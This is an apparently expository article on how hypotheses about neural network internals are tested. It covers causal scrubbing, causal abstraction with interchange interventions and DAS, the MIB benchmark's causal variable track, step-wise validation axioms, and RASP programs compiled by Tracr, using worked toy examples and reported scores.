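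If the reference row is "x a x b", the correct output at the third position is 2/3. The head's partner is the average of the marks, so the checker can choose any row with two "x"s among the first three letters, such as "a x x d", whose marks are 0, 1, 1. For the MLP at the first position, the checker then picks a row that doesn't begin with "x", such as "b a d x". For the second position it might draw "d x a a", and for the third "b b x a". The MLP's outputs on these three rows are again 0, 1, 1, and the head averages them to 2/3. This matches the result for the reference row, although the MLP never processed that row.

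In the real network, the MLP reads all three letters from one row. To give each position a different row, the checker treats $G$ as a tree in which every path from the input to the output has its own copy of the input. Replacing an activation then means replacing every copy of the input that leads to it. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, which makes the method slow for detailed hypotheses about large networks.

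Suppose a different network's MLP also carries some information about which letter it reads. It writes 1 for "x", 0.3 for "a" and 0 for "b" and "d". An extra head calculates the share of "a"s and subtracts 0.3 times that share, so the final outputs are correct on every row. The submitter doesn't know this and submits the same hypothesis as before. In the run above, the MLP's outputs would still be 0, 1, 1, but the extra head counts as unimportant, so it receives a random row. If that row is "a b a x", the head subtracts 0.2 and the output is 0.47. Over the whole dataset, the average squared error rises from 0 to about 0.011, which shows that the network uses more than the marks.

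If the MLP carried the letter's identity but no later component used it, the outputs would not change and the hypothesis would pass. This is the right result, because the hypothesis is about the information the behaviour depends on, not all the information the MLP carries.

### Why the replacements come from real inputs

Earlier work often set unimportant components to zero or to their average. Redwood Research argues that this tests the wrong claim. Someone who calls a component unimportant usually means that it carries no relevant information about the input, not that the network would run normally without it. Replacing its activation with one from a random input keeps the component's usual range of values and removes only its connection to the current input. In frac_prevs, the average mark is 1/4, a value the MLP never produces, and a trained network could respond unpredictably to such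 a value.

The appendix gives an example of a network that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but learned during training to fall back on M3 whenever M2 is switched off. If an experimenter sets M2 to zero, M3 takes over and M2 looks irrelevant. If the experimenter uses a random M2 activation instead, the network gets no signal to switch to M3, and performance drops as it should.

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the behaviour intact if the hypothesis is right. Causal abstraction, by contrast, tests predictions about how a swap changes the behaviour, such as whether the running share falls by the right amount when the MLP's output for "x" is replaced with its output for "a".

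### Scores from the two original studies

To put scrubbed losses on a common scale, Redwood Research reports the percentage of loss recovered:

$$100 \times \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs, which is 0.125 for frac_prevs. The hypothesis that overlooked the extra head has a scrubbed loss of 0.011, so it recovers 91 percent. The percentage can be negative or exceed 100, and according to the appendix it is not very meaningful as a fraction.

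The first study examined a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and its nesting depth never becomes negative. Redwood Research tested three claims:

- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the numbers are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, while head 2.1 checks the nesting depth. This hypothesis recovered 93 percent of the loss.
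- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first parenthesis and from head 0.0, which computes the proportion of opening parentheses. Adding this claim lowered the score to 88 percent.
- Head 2.1 uses a separate depth check at each position. Adding this to the original claim gave 84 percent.

All three together recovered 72 percent. More detailed claims allow more exchanges, so small inaccuracies accumulate. Testing the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

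The 72 percent figure overstates how well the scrubbed network performed. The original loss was 0.0003 and the shuffled loss 4.30, so the scrubbed loss was about 1.22. Only 26 percent of the strings were balanced, and assigning every string a 26 percent chance of being balanced would give a loss of 0.57, which is better than the scrubbed network's. The shuffled loss is so high because the network makes very confident predictions, which add heavily to the loss when they are wrong. A hypothesis can therefore recover much of the gap between the shuffled and original losses even when the scrubbed network performs badly.

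The second study concerns induction, a way of continuing repeated text. If "Dursley" has already appeared and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", a language model can predict "ley" by finding the earlier "Durs" and copying what followed. In the usual explanation, a head in the first layer records, at each token, which token came before it. An induction head in the next layer then searches for a token whose predecessor matches the current one and copies it.

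*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this explanation in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The model's loss was 0.160 on text where induction is likely to help. Giving the induction heads a different text raised the loss to 0.213, which is the baseline here and differs from the one used for parentheses. Each score is the percentage of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis closes. The table gives scores for the induction heads' queries, keys and values tested separately, then for all three together.

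| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual explanation | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Includes the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Simplifies three of those heads for queries, scrubs them for keys | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
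| Adds a rule for unusual attention to the previous token | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The usual explanation closed only about a third of the gap, even though two of its three parts seemed adequate when tested alone. This is good evidence that the induction heads in this model use additional information, such as matches over several tokens. One hypothesis reached the highest score, 91 percent, by making fewer claims. The researchers then accepted a lower score for a more specific hypothesis, in which three of the first-layer heads act as if each token attended only to itself.

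These hypotheses use less of the format than the ones about parentheses. The interpretation is a copy of $G$ without the unimportant edges, and its nodes compute the network's own activations rather than anything simpler. The study therefore tests which paths carry the information, much like a test of a circuit file, but it uses finer paths and random replacements.

### How a false hypothesis can score well

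Causal scrubbing compares two averages, so a hypothesis can be wrong about individual inputs and still get a perfect score. For example, if we remove the extra head from the frac_prevs network whose MLP writes 0.3 for each "a", nothing corrects for the 0.3, and the network outputs 0.77 instead of 0.67 at the third position of "x a x b". The checker may exchange the "a" for a "b", which corrects this output, but elsewhere it will exchange a "b" for an "a" and introduce an error. The average squared error is about 0.011 both before and after scrubbing, so the hypothesis that the MLP marks only "x" scores 100 percent, even though the letter "a" affects the outputs.

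Redwood Research deliberately chose to compare averages because a network's outputs may contain noise that has no bearing on why it performs well, and comparing individual outputs would require the submitter to explain that noise too. This is reasonable for explaining why the average loss is low, but less reasonable for predicting behaviour on new data, where what looked like noise may start to matter. Comparing outputs for each input would expose the error in the example above, but it would still miss some omissions. A reply to a reader's comment on the appendix gives the example of a network that computes $\sin x + \sin x - \sin x$, where one of the three parts can reproduce the full output.

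Scrubbing can even make a network look much better than it is. In an example from the appendix, a network has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, which it cannot calculate. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The network guesses in easy mode and says "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average of 0.25 points. Suppose someone submits the false hypothesis that it gives the correct answer in hard mode. For a hard question, the checker can then substitute any input with the same hypothesised answer. Half the time, this is an easy question on which the network's guess matches the correct answer to the hard question. The average rises to 2.6 points because the checker used the correct answer to choose the substitute.

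As a remedy, the appendix proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. If the score changes a lot, the hypothesis left out something important. Here the adversary would add the mode, so the checker could swap hard questions only for other hard questions. The average would return to 0.25, exposing the error. The proposal is incomplete because nobody knew how to combine two hypotheses that redraw the network in incompatible ways. The appendix also suggests that probably no efficient checker can reject every false explanation.

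Other limits come from the data. The checker can exchange activations only between inputs in $D$ on which a variable has exactly the same value. With long rows in frac_prevs, it could not exchange a running share of 0.50 for one of 0.51, even if the submitter expected the exchange to have almost no effect. For rare combinations of features, it may find no second input at all. It also can't distinguish two features that always occur together, and confusing two that usually do barely lowers the score. An early hypothesis about the parentheses network omitted the check for an opening parenthesis at the start, yet it recovered 88 percent. Adding the check raised the score to 93 percent, but the researchers could not have known from the 88 percent alone that anything specific was missing.

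Finally, the method does not score hypotheses on how informative they are. A submission for frac_prevs could contain a single variable, the running share, paired with the network's output. The checker would exchange outputs only between rows with the same share, so the submission would score 100 percent with a hypothesis that is true but doesn't describe the mechanism. Since added detail usually lowers the score, a leaderboard that ranked submissions by loss recovered would reward vague ones. MIB solves a similar problem with large circuits by counting edges. Redwood Research had no comparable measure for hypotheses, only the idea of a budget that limits how much a hypothesis may restrict the exchanges.

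### The strongest prediction a hypothesis makes

One of the method's developers later regretted presenting it as a test that hypotheses pass or fail. This developer prefers to see causal scrubbing as a way to derive the strongest prediction a hypothesis makes, which is that making all the permitted exchanges together will leave the average behaviour unchanged. If the result doesn't match the prediction, that counts against the hypothesis. A match is more informative the more easily the prediction could have failed, and the single-variable submission scored perfectly because its prediction carried little risk of failing.

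A theorem in the appendix makes "most aggressive" more precise. Causal scrubbing gives each node of $I$ inputs with the same joint distribution as on ordinary data. Of all the ways to choose inputs that meet this condition, it has the highest entropy, meaning it randomises the most. But the most random exchanges aren't always the most damaging, as the hash example shows. A stricter checker could search for the permitted exchanges that count most against the hypothesis, which is close to the proposal for an adversary.

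This reading helps with false positives, but it doesn't settle what a score of 72 or 86 percent means. Taken literally, the prediction failed in both cases. Redwood Research acknowledges that it is inconsistent to make the method as strict as possible about which exchanges it permits, yet accept hypotheses that don't fully preserve performance. Researchers can use scores to compare how much performance different hypotheses preserve on the same network and baseline, but the method doesn't define how much is enough.

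### What remains in use

Variengien, one of the researchers who found the name circuit in GPT-2 small, used causal scrubbing to test it while working at Redwood Research. The original study made no claims about the MLPs, so the first experiment left them all in place and scrubbed every attention head outside the circuit. The method's developers considered their results on this circuit mediocre. Within months they abandoned interpretability research, in part because they had concluded from low scores that faithful explanations of realistic networks were unattainable.

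Swapping activations between inputs has spread further than the full recursive procedure. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making it common to replace activations with those from other inputs instead of with averages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit.

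In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers with most of their weights set to zero, which made the circuits for simple tasks about 16 times smaller. They acknowledge that these circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and they validated them by replacing activations outside them with averages. They also tested one explanation by using it to predict a mistake. In their account, the model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, much as frac_prevs averages its marks. More text should therefore dilute the signal, and the complete model did choose the wrong closing brackets on longer lists.

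## How does causal abstraction match an algorithm to a network?

Unlike causal scrubbing, causal abstraction predicts how a swap will change a network's output, so the submission needs an algorithm that the checker can run. This algorithm, called the high-level model, is a short list of variables with an equation for each. A correspondence map links each variable to the part of the network that represents it. The checker changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the network and compares the outputs.

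For frac_prevs with rows of four letters, the high-level model has four letters $X_j$, four marks $M_j$ and four running shares $F_i$. Its equations are the two steps of the claimed mechanism: $M_j$ is 1 if $X_j$ is "x" and 0 otherwise, and $F_i$ is the average of the marks up to position $i$. As before, the map ties $M_j$ to the first-layer MLP's output at position $j$, and $F_i$ to the second-layer head's output at position $i$.

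The checker swaps the first mark from "a a x b" into the run on "x a x b" in both the algorithm and the network. For the algorithm, it runs "a a x b" and finds $M_1 = 0$, then runs "x a x b" with $M_1$ held at 0. The fourth output falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The submission passes if the network's fourth output also falls to 1/4 after the matching swap.

The checker can also change several variables at once, taking each value from a different input. If it takes $M_2$ from "b x a d" as well, the marks become 0, 1, 1, 0 and the fourth output should go back to 1/2.

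### When each variable has its own neurons

*Causal Abstraction* sets out the general theory. In its simplest version, the map divides the network's activations into separate groups, one for each variable and one that the algorithm ignores. For each variable, a function $\pi$ translates the group's activations into a value of that variable. In the compiled frac_prevs network, $\pi$ for $M_1$ reads the mark's dimension of the MLP's output at the first position.

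The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_i\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that the map can translate. Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ stands for all the network's activations after the intervention, and $\tau$ translates them into the algorithm's variables. On the right, $\omega$ translates the intervention itself, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ stands for the values of all the algorithm's variables after it. Both routes must give the same values for every variable, including the intermediate ones.

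A map of this kind can ignore activations, combine several into one variable, and treat different values as the same. The map for frac_prevs ignores the first attention layer, combines the dimensions of the MLP output, and treats the MLP's outputs for "a", "b" and "d" as the same value, 0.

An algorithm can match a network's output on every input and still fail this condition. For example, a network can find the larger of two positive numbers by adding their sum to the difference between them and halving the result. Two neurons, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, hold the difference, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose we propose that these neurons carry a yes/no variable, "is the first number larger?", and that the network uses it to pick a number. On the inputs 5 and 3, the neurons hold 2 and 0, which the map translates as "yes". If we put these values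 into the neurons during the run on 1 and 4, the network returns (2 + 0 + 1 + 4)/2 = 3.5. The algorithm, with its variable set to "yes", picks the first number and returns 1. *Causal Abstraction* presents this algorithm and network as an exact match, but they don't meet the paper's own definition of one.

*Causal Abstraction* also describes a network built by hand to match an algorithm. The input is four shapes in two pairs, and the answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. In the network's first hidden layer, four neurons carry the result for the first pair and the other four carry the result for the second. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs. Replacing both results at once, each with its value from its own counterfactual input, gives $81^3$ = 531,441 cases, few enough for a program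 to check them all. The paper reports that the network and the algorithm always agree.

### When variables share neurons

Training rarely gives each variable its own neurons. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a tiny network that returns 1 if two input bits are both 1. The network rotates the input $(x_1, x_2)$ by 20 degrees and stores the result in two neurons, so each neuron's value depends on both bits. For example, $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.94, -0.34)$ and $(0, 1)$ becomes $(0.34, 0.94)$.

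Suppose the original input is $(1, 0)$ and we want to set the second bit to 1 by taking it from $(0, 1)$. If we copy only the second neuron, the network holds $(0.94, 0.94)$, which doesn't correspond to any input, and it outputs 0, while the algorithm predicts 1. But if we undo the rotation, copy the second coordinate and rotate back, the network holds $(1.28, 0.60)$, its normal state for the input $(1, 1)$, and it outputs 1.

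This is a distributed interchange intervention. The function that undoes the rotation is a featurizer, an invertible function that rewrites activations in coordinates where a variable is easier to isolate. Because it is invertible, the checker can return to the network's original coordinates after the swap without losing any other information.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a suitable rotation by training. It starts with random orthogonal directions and swaps the activations along them between pairs of inputs. It then adjusts the directions to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. DAS needs the algorithm from the start because the algorithm supplies the correct output for each swap. The weights of a network trained on the task with four shapes reveal nothing obvious, but DAS found a rotation under which the equality algorithm is a constructive abstraction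 of that network.

Many researchers assume that networks represent variables as directions, in which case rotations are enough. *Causal Abstraction* does not make this assumption, because researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. It allows any invertible function, but the test can become much easier to pass when invertibility is the only restriction.

### Counting the agreements

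The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow c}(b)\,\big]$$

$D$ is a set of input pairs, each with an original input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$. $\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ when variable $X$ is set to the value it takes on $c$, and $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If $b$ and $c$ are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is how often the algorithm and the network give the same output.

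A map can get a respectable score even if it points to a part of the network that has no effect. Suppose a submitter ties the marks in frac_prevs to the first attention layer, which does nothing in the compiled network, so swapping its output never changes the network's answer. If the letters are "x", "a", "b" and "d" with equal probability, the first mark is the same in both rows 5/8 of the time. The algorithm also predicts no change in those cases, so the submission gets an IIA of 62.5 percent. If the checker used only pairs with different first marks, the submission would get 0. An IIA therefore means little without the score that a map with no effect would get on the same pairs.

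### The submission form in MIB

MIB's causal variable track turns this theory into a set of files. According to BlackboxNLP, an entry needs a Python script that defines an invertible featurizer, written as an extension of the benchmark's `Featurizer` class. A second script specifies the token positions where the featurizer applies. The entry also includes a folder with the trained featurizer, its trained inverse and a list of indices. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* explains that these indices pick out the coordinates that carry the variable. If MIB included frac_prevs, an entry for $M_1$ might contain:

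```
featurizer:          h -> R h     (R puts the mark on coordinate 0)
inverse featurizer:  z -> R^T z
indices:             [0]
token position:      the first letter
```

The checker runs the network on the counterfactual input, applies the featurizer and saves coordinate 0. It then runs the original input up to the same layer, applies the featurizer, replaces coordinate 0 with the saved value, applies the inverse and runs the remaining layers. It repeats this on private pairs of inputs and reports the IIA.

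A submission needs a script to locate a variable because the variable's token position can change between prompts. In a multiple-choice question, the letter of the correct option appears at a different token in each prompt, so Mueller and colleagues let submitters use a script to set the position for each example. This avoids the fixed spans that a circuit with positions needs.

For multiple-choice questions, the benchmark's algorithm has two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter the network outputs. Suppose the original question labels its options A to D and the fourth is correct, while in the counterfactual question the correct option is the second, labeled Q. If the checker swaps in the counterfactual position, the network should answer B, the label of the second option in the original question. If it swaps in the counterfactual output letter, the network should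 answer Q. Because these predictions differ, the pair of questions can be used to distinguish the two variables.

The table gives private-test results for Llama-3.1 8B from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The first number is the average IIA over layers, in percent, and the second is the best layer. "Selected neurons" means a program learned which of the network's own dimensions to swap. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions chosen from many.

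| Method | Output letter | Option position | Country of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 100 | 77 / 91 | 58 / 64 | 54 / 65 |
| Selected neurons | 86 / 100 | 66 / 73 | 53 / 59 | 47 / 58 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 80 / 99 | 58 / 65 | 50 / 57 | 38 / 55 |
| Whole vector | 77 / 100 | 46 / 68 | 47 / 53 | 35 / 45 |

DAS has the best average for all four variables, which is unsurprising because it is the only method here that learns its coordinates from the algorithm. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders' features were generally no better than the network's own dimensions for isolating these variables.

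The perfect score for swapping the whole vector shows that some variables are an easy test, since copying everything at the last token in a late enough layer copies the answer itself. The option position is a better test, and DAS's 91 percent in the best layer is good evidence that Llama represents it separately from the letter. This result does not explain how Llama finds the correct option, because the benchmark's algorithm uses a lookup table for that step.

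A city's country is one of the attributes in a task called RAVEL, along with its continent and language. Half of the questions are about the attribute that the checker swaps, so the answer should change. The other half are about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. A submission that did nothing would be right about half the time, so an average of 58 is only slightly better than no intervention. Later entries from one team, which added non-linear steps to DAS, raised the average to 70.

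### Carrying the one

In the benchmark's algorithm for adding two-digit numbers, a carry variable is 1 if the last digits add up to ten or more. The algorithm adds the carry to the tens. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47 the carry is 0. If the checker takes the carry from 30 + 47 and inserts it into 17 + 25, the algorithm returns 32, and the network should too.

Half of the test pairs are random. In about half of those, both sums have the same carry, so the answer should not change. In the non-random pairs, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, the sums have the same tens digits but different carries, so the answer should always change. A submission that never changes the answer would score about 25 percent.

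On Llama-3.1, DAS averages 54 percent and reaches 65 percent in the best layer. On Gemma-2, a smaller model from Google, it averages 31 percent and reaches 35 percent. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. Only Llama reads a two-digit number as a single token, which may explain the difference. They also say that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that a rotation cannot isolate.

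Causal abstraction allows rival algorithms, but the leaderboard's format does not let submitters propose one. Mueller and colleagues supply the high-level model, and the submitter only names the location and coordinates of one variable. Someone who discovers that Llama adds numbers by a different method can only submit a bad map for the benchmark's method. The low score would look the same as if they had failed to find a carry variable that does exist.

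Fixing the algorithm makes the scores comparable, because every submitter has to find the same variable. It also prevents them from choosing a variable that is easy to find but explains little. The benchmark leaves out every example where the network answers the original or the counterfactual question incorrectly, so an algorithm that explains correct additions can score well even if it doesn't explain the network's mistakes.

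### How the swaps differ from causal scrubbing

Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing both require a graph and a map, and in practice both compare only final outputs. But a vague submission passes causal scrubbing more easily, because causal scrubbing makes only the exchanges the submission allows. Suppose someone claims that the MLP in frac_prevs stores the whole row at every position and that the head computes the share from the copy at the first position. If the graph also connects the head to the other copies, causal scrubbing can exchange the MLP's outputs only between identical rows, so nothing changes and the hypothesis scores 100 percent. But an interchange intervention can take the first copy from "a b b b" and insert it into "x a x b". The algorithm then predicts 0 for the fourth output, while the network returns 1/4 because it still reads the "x" at the third position.

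IIA also compares outputs one by one, so errors on different rows cannot cancel out as they can in causal scrubbing's average. Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect, because it can combine dozens of inputs in a single run, while an ordinary interchange intervention on two variables combines at most three. *Causal Abstraction* also defines recursive interventions, in which the replacement value comes from a run that already contains replacements, and its theory covers causal scrubbing. The two methods are therefore mostly alike, but they can still give different results for the same submission.

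### Checking the steps as well as the output

IIA is a weaker test than the theory behind it, because it compares only the output, while the theory compares all the variables. Suppose an algorithm for frac_prevs has the MLP pass on each letter's identity and the head calculate the share of "x"s. In the compiled network, the MLP's mark is 0 for "a", "b" and "d" alike. If the checker replaces an "a" with a "b", the output changes in neither the algorithm nor the network, and the IIA is 100 percent. But no function $\pi$ could recover the letter from the mark, so this algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of the network under that map.

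Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms that would expose the error. They divide the network $t$ into steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and write the explanation as a program $h$ with the same number of steps. The submitter has to supply two translations for each step. The abstraction function $\alpha_i$ turns the network's activations after step $i$ into the program's values, and the concretization function $\gamma_i$ turns the program's values back into activations. Each equation must hold with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on a random input $x$:

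- **Prefix equivalence:** $\alpha_i(t_{1:i}(x)) = h_{1:i}(\alpha_0(x))$. The network and the program both run from the beginning to step $i$ and should reach the same state.
- **Component equivalence:** $\alpha_i(t_{1:i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{1:i-1}(x)))$. The program carries out only step $i$, starting from the network's own state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** $t(x) = t_{i+1:n}(\gamma_i(h_{1:i}(\alpha_0(x))))$. The program runs up to step $i$, the network finishes, and the output should be the same as usual.
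- **Component replaceability:** $t(x) = t_{i+1:n}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{1:i-1}(x)))))$. The program replaces only step $i$.

With the false claim about letters, $\alpha_1$ would have to recover each letter from its mark. It would always recover an "x" correctly, but it could only guess among the other three letters. It would get each letter right half the time and a full row of four letters right 1/16 of the time, so prefix equivalence would fail on about 94 percent of rows.

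The translations also determine how to judge the rival explanation that the MLP marks every letter that is *not* "x". If $\alpha_1$ translates an activation of 1 as "not x", the compiled network refutes the rival immediately. If it translates 0 as "not x", the two explanations make the same claim with the labels reversed. MIB's form has entries for which coordinates carry a variable, but not for which value of a coordinate stands for which value of the variable.

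The prefix axioms are needed as well as the component axioms because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 10 percent. To estimate $\varepsilon$, the checker counts the failures on a test set and takes the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval.

### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tested their axioms on a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. Each input is a formula with ten clauses and up to five variables. A shorter formula of the same form, with two clauses, is "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)". The network has to decide whether at least one assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. It was right on 99.76 percent of test formulas.

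The explanation describes the network as a three-step program. The first layer parses the text into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons in the MLP test whether particular assignments satisfy the formula. There are only 32 possible assignments, so the network can test them all. The output step returns "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

Describing the neurons was the difficult part. In a simple description, each neuron becomes active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. But some neurons become less active when certain assignments satisfy it, so Palumbo and colleagues also trained decision trees, which can express more complicated rules. The table gives estimated failure rates for the first two steps, with a row for each description of the neurons.

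| Step | Internal state differs | Output changes if the program runs up to this step |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Test assignments, simple description | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Test assignments, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple description preserves the output better than the decision trees do, but it predicts the wrong pattern of active neurons for almost a third of formulas. A checker that tested only outputs would rank it above the decision trees, which describe the neurons more accurately. This is the best evidence in the paper for testing the steps separately.

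The results also depend on the translations. Parsing matched on every test formula, but only when Palumbo and colleagues treated "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" as equal. When order counted, the failure rate rose to 85 percent. Ignoring the order seems fair, because it doesn't affect the meaning and has little effect on the second layer. The choice of $\gamma_2$ is harder to justify. A neuron counted as active above 0.5, but $\gamma_2$ set active neurons to 2. Without this boost, replacing the first two steps changed the output on 13.5 percent of formulas for the simple description and 24.9 percent for the decision trees. The low figures in the table therefore show that the network gives the right answer when its neurons exaggerate the predicted signal.

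Equality is also hard to define for numbers that vary continuously. Palumbo and colleagues tested a published explanation of a network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. The explanation passed perfectly when they treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the program and the network. It failed on every input when they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place. The looser definition ignores differences that don't affect the answer, but it weakens the test of the internal steps.

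Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as complementary to causal abstraction, and the carry example shows why both are useful. Suppose a network calculates and stores the carry but never uses it, working out the tens from the original digits instead. A program that includes both the digits and the carry could satisfy all four axioms, because each test uses only one input and the stored carry always agrees with the digits. An interchange intervention breaks that agreement. When the carry from 30 + 47 is substituted into 17 + 25, the algorithm returns 32, but this network would still return 42.

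### Grading partial matches

The definition of constructive abstraction allows no errors, but trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly. *Causal Abstraction* therefore defines an approximate version that depends on three choices:

- a measure of similarity between the network's translated state and the algorithm's state;
- a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how often the checker tries each one;
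- a statistic that combines the results, such as the average or the worst case.

IIA is the average of a similarity that is 1 for equal outputs and 0 for different ones. Other combinations of similarity and statistic can give a different impression of the same submission. For example, the useless map that ties the marks to the first attention layer has an IIA of 62.5 percent when the checker swaps the first mark and compares the fourth output. In the other 37.5 percent of cases, the fourth output is wrong by 0.25, so the largest error is 0.25 and the average over all cases is about 0.09.

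Mueller and colleagues use a numerical error to score the match on the name task in GPT-2 small. Their algorithm predicts the difference between the two names' logits from two variables, the identity and the position of the repeated name. An exact-match score would have treated every small deviation as a complete failure. The mean squared error for position was 1.93 with DAS and 2.26 with swapping whole head outputs.

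*Causal Abstraction* lets the user choose the measure and the passing mark, because a safety application may need perfect agreement on some inputs and less on others. This is reasonable for a general theory, but it leaves "approximately abstracts" without a fixed meaning. Two submissions are comparable only if a checker makes the same three choices for both.

The theory can express more algorithms than current checkers can test. *Causal Abstraction* represents a sorting procedure for lists of any length as a model with infinitely many variables, then simplifies it to a model with loops. A checker can run only a finite number of interventions, so it can refute the match but can't prove that it holds for every list.

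Some ablations are harder to express, because with interchange interventions the map covers only activations that occur on some input. If the MLP in a trained frac_prevs network never outputs zero, setting its output to zero doesn't correspond to any value of the mark, so the algorithm makes no prediction. *Causal Abstraction* can still describe this ablation, but only with a different high-level model, which has an input, an output and a switch for whether a component is intact. This model can represent that removing the MLP ruins the answer, but it has no variable for the mark. The paper describes tests of circuits in the same way.

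## Can an explanation be submitted as a program?

A high-level model for causal abstraction usually has a fixed list of variables. For frac_prevs on rows of four letters, it needs four marks and four running shares, and covering rows of five letters takes a larger model. A program can cover rows of every length with the same few lines. A checker can also run the program on any input and compare its output with the network's.

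Most programming languages are too permissive for explaining a transformer. A Python program can repeat a step any number of times, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021, has only operations that roughly correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program is therefore a claim about what the MLPs compute and which positions the attention heads read.

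### frac_prevs in four lines

Every RASP variable holds one value for each position. Two variables are available from the start: `tokens` holds the input, and `indices` holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. The submitter builds new variables with three operations:

- An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, as an MLP does. On a word of five letters, `3 * indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.
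- `select` compares every position with every other and returns a selector, which is a table of ones and zeros. It corresponds to the weights $A$ that an attention head computes.
- `aggregate` takes a selector and a variable, and averages the variable over the selected positions. Together with `select`, it does the work of one attention head.

With the variable names that Khan and colleagues give, and in slightly simplified notation, frac_prevs looks like this:

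```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
bools      = 1 if is_x else 0
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, bools)
```

On "x a x b", the first line gives true, false, true, false, and the second turns these into the marks 1, 0, 1, 0. The third line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones:

$$\texttt{prevs} = \begin{bmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

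The last line averages the marks that each row selects. The third row selects the marks 1, 0 and 1, so the third output is 2/3. A fifth letter would add a row and a column to the table, but the program would stay the same.

### Networks with a known program

Tracr, the compiler that produced the frac_prevs network, first converts a RASP program into a graph and determines which values each variable can take. Each elementwise operation becomes an MLP, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head. Tracr then assigns these parts to layers so that every variable is computed before another part uses it. Finally, it gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes the weight matrices. Every layer has its head before its MLP, but the frac_prevs program needs an MLP followed by a head, so the network's first head and last MLP are idle.

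Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, although they had to rewrite some of them. For example, the original program for sorting numbers with duplicates combines two selectors with "or", which Tracr can't do. Their version adds to each number a small multiple of its position, so that no two numbers are equal.

A compiled network gives researchers a known answer to test their methods against, but unlike in a trained network, most of its weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The frac_prevs network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine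 similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original network used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a number, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single quantity, so the program's labels no longer described its activations correctly.

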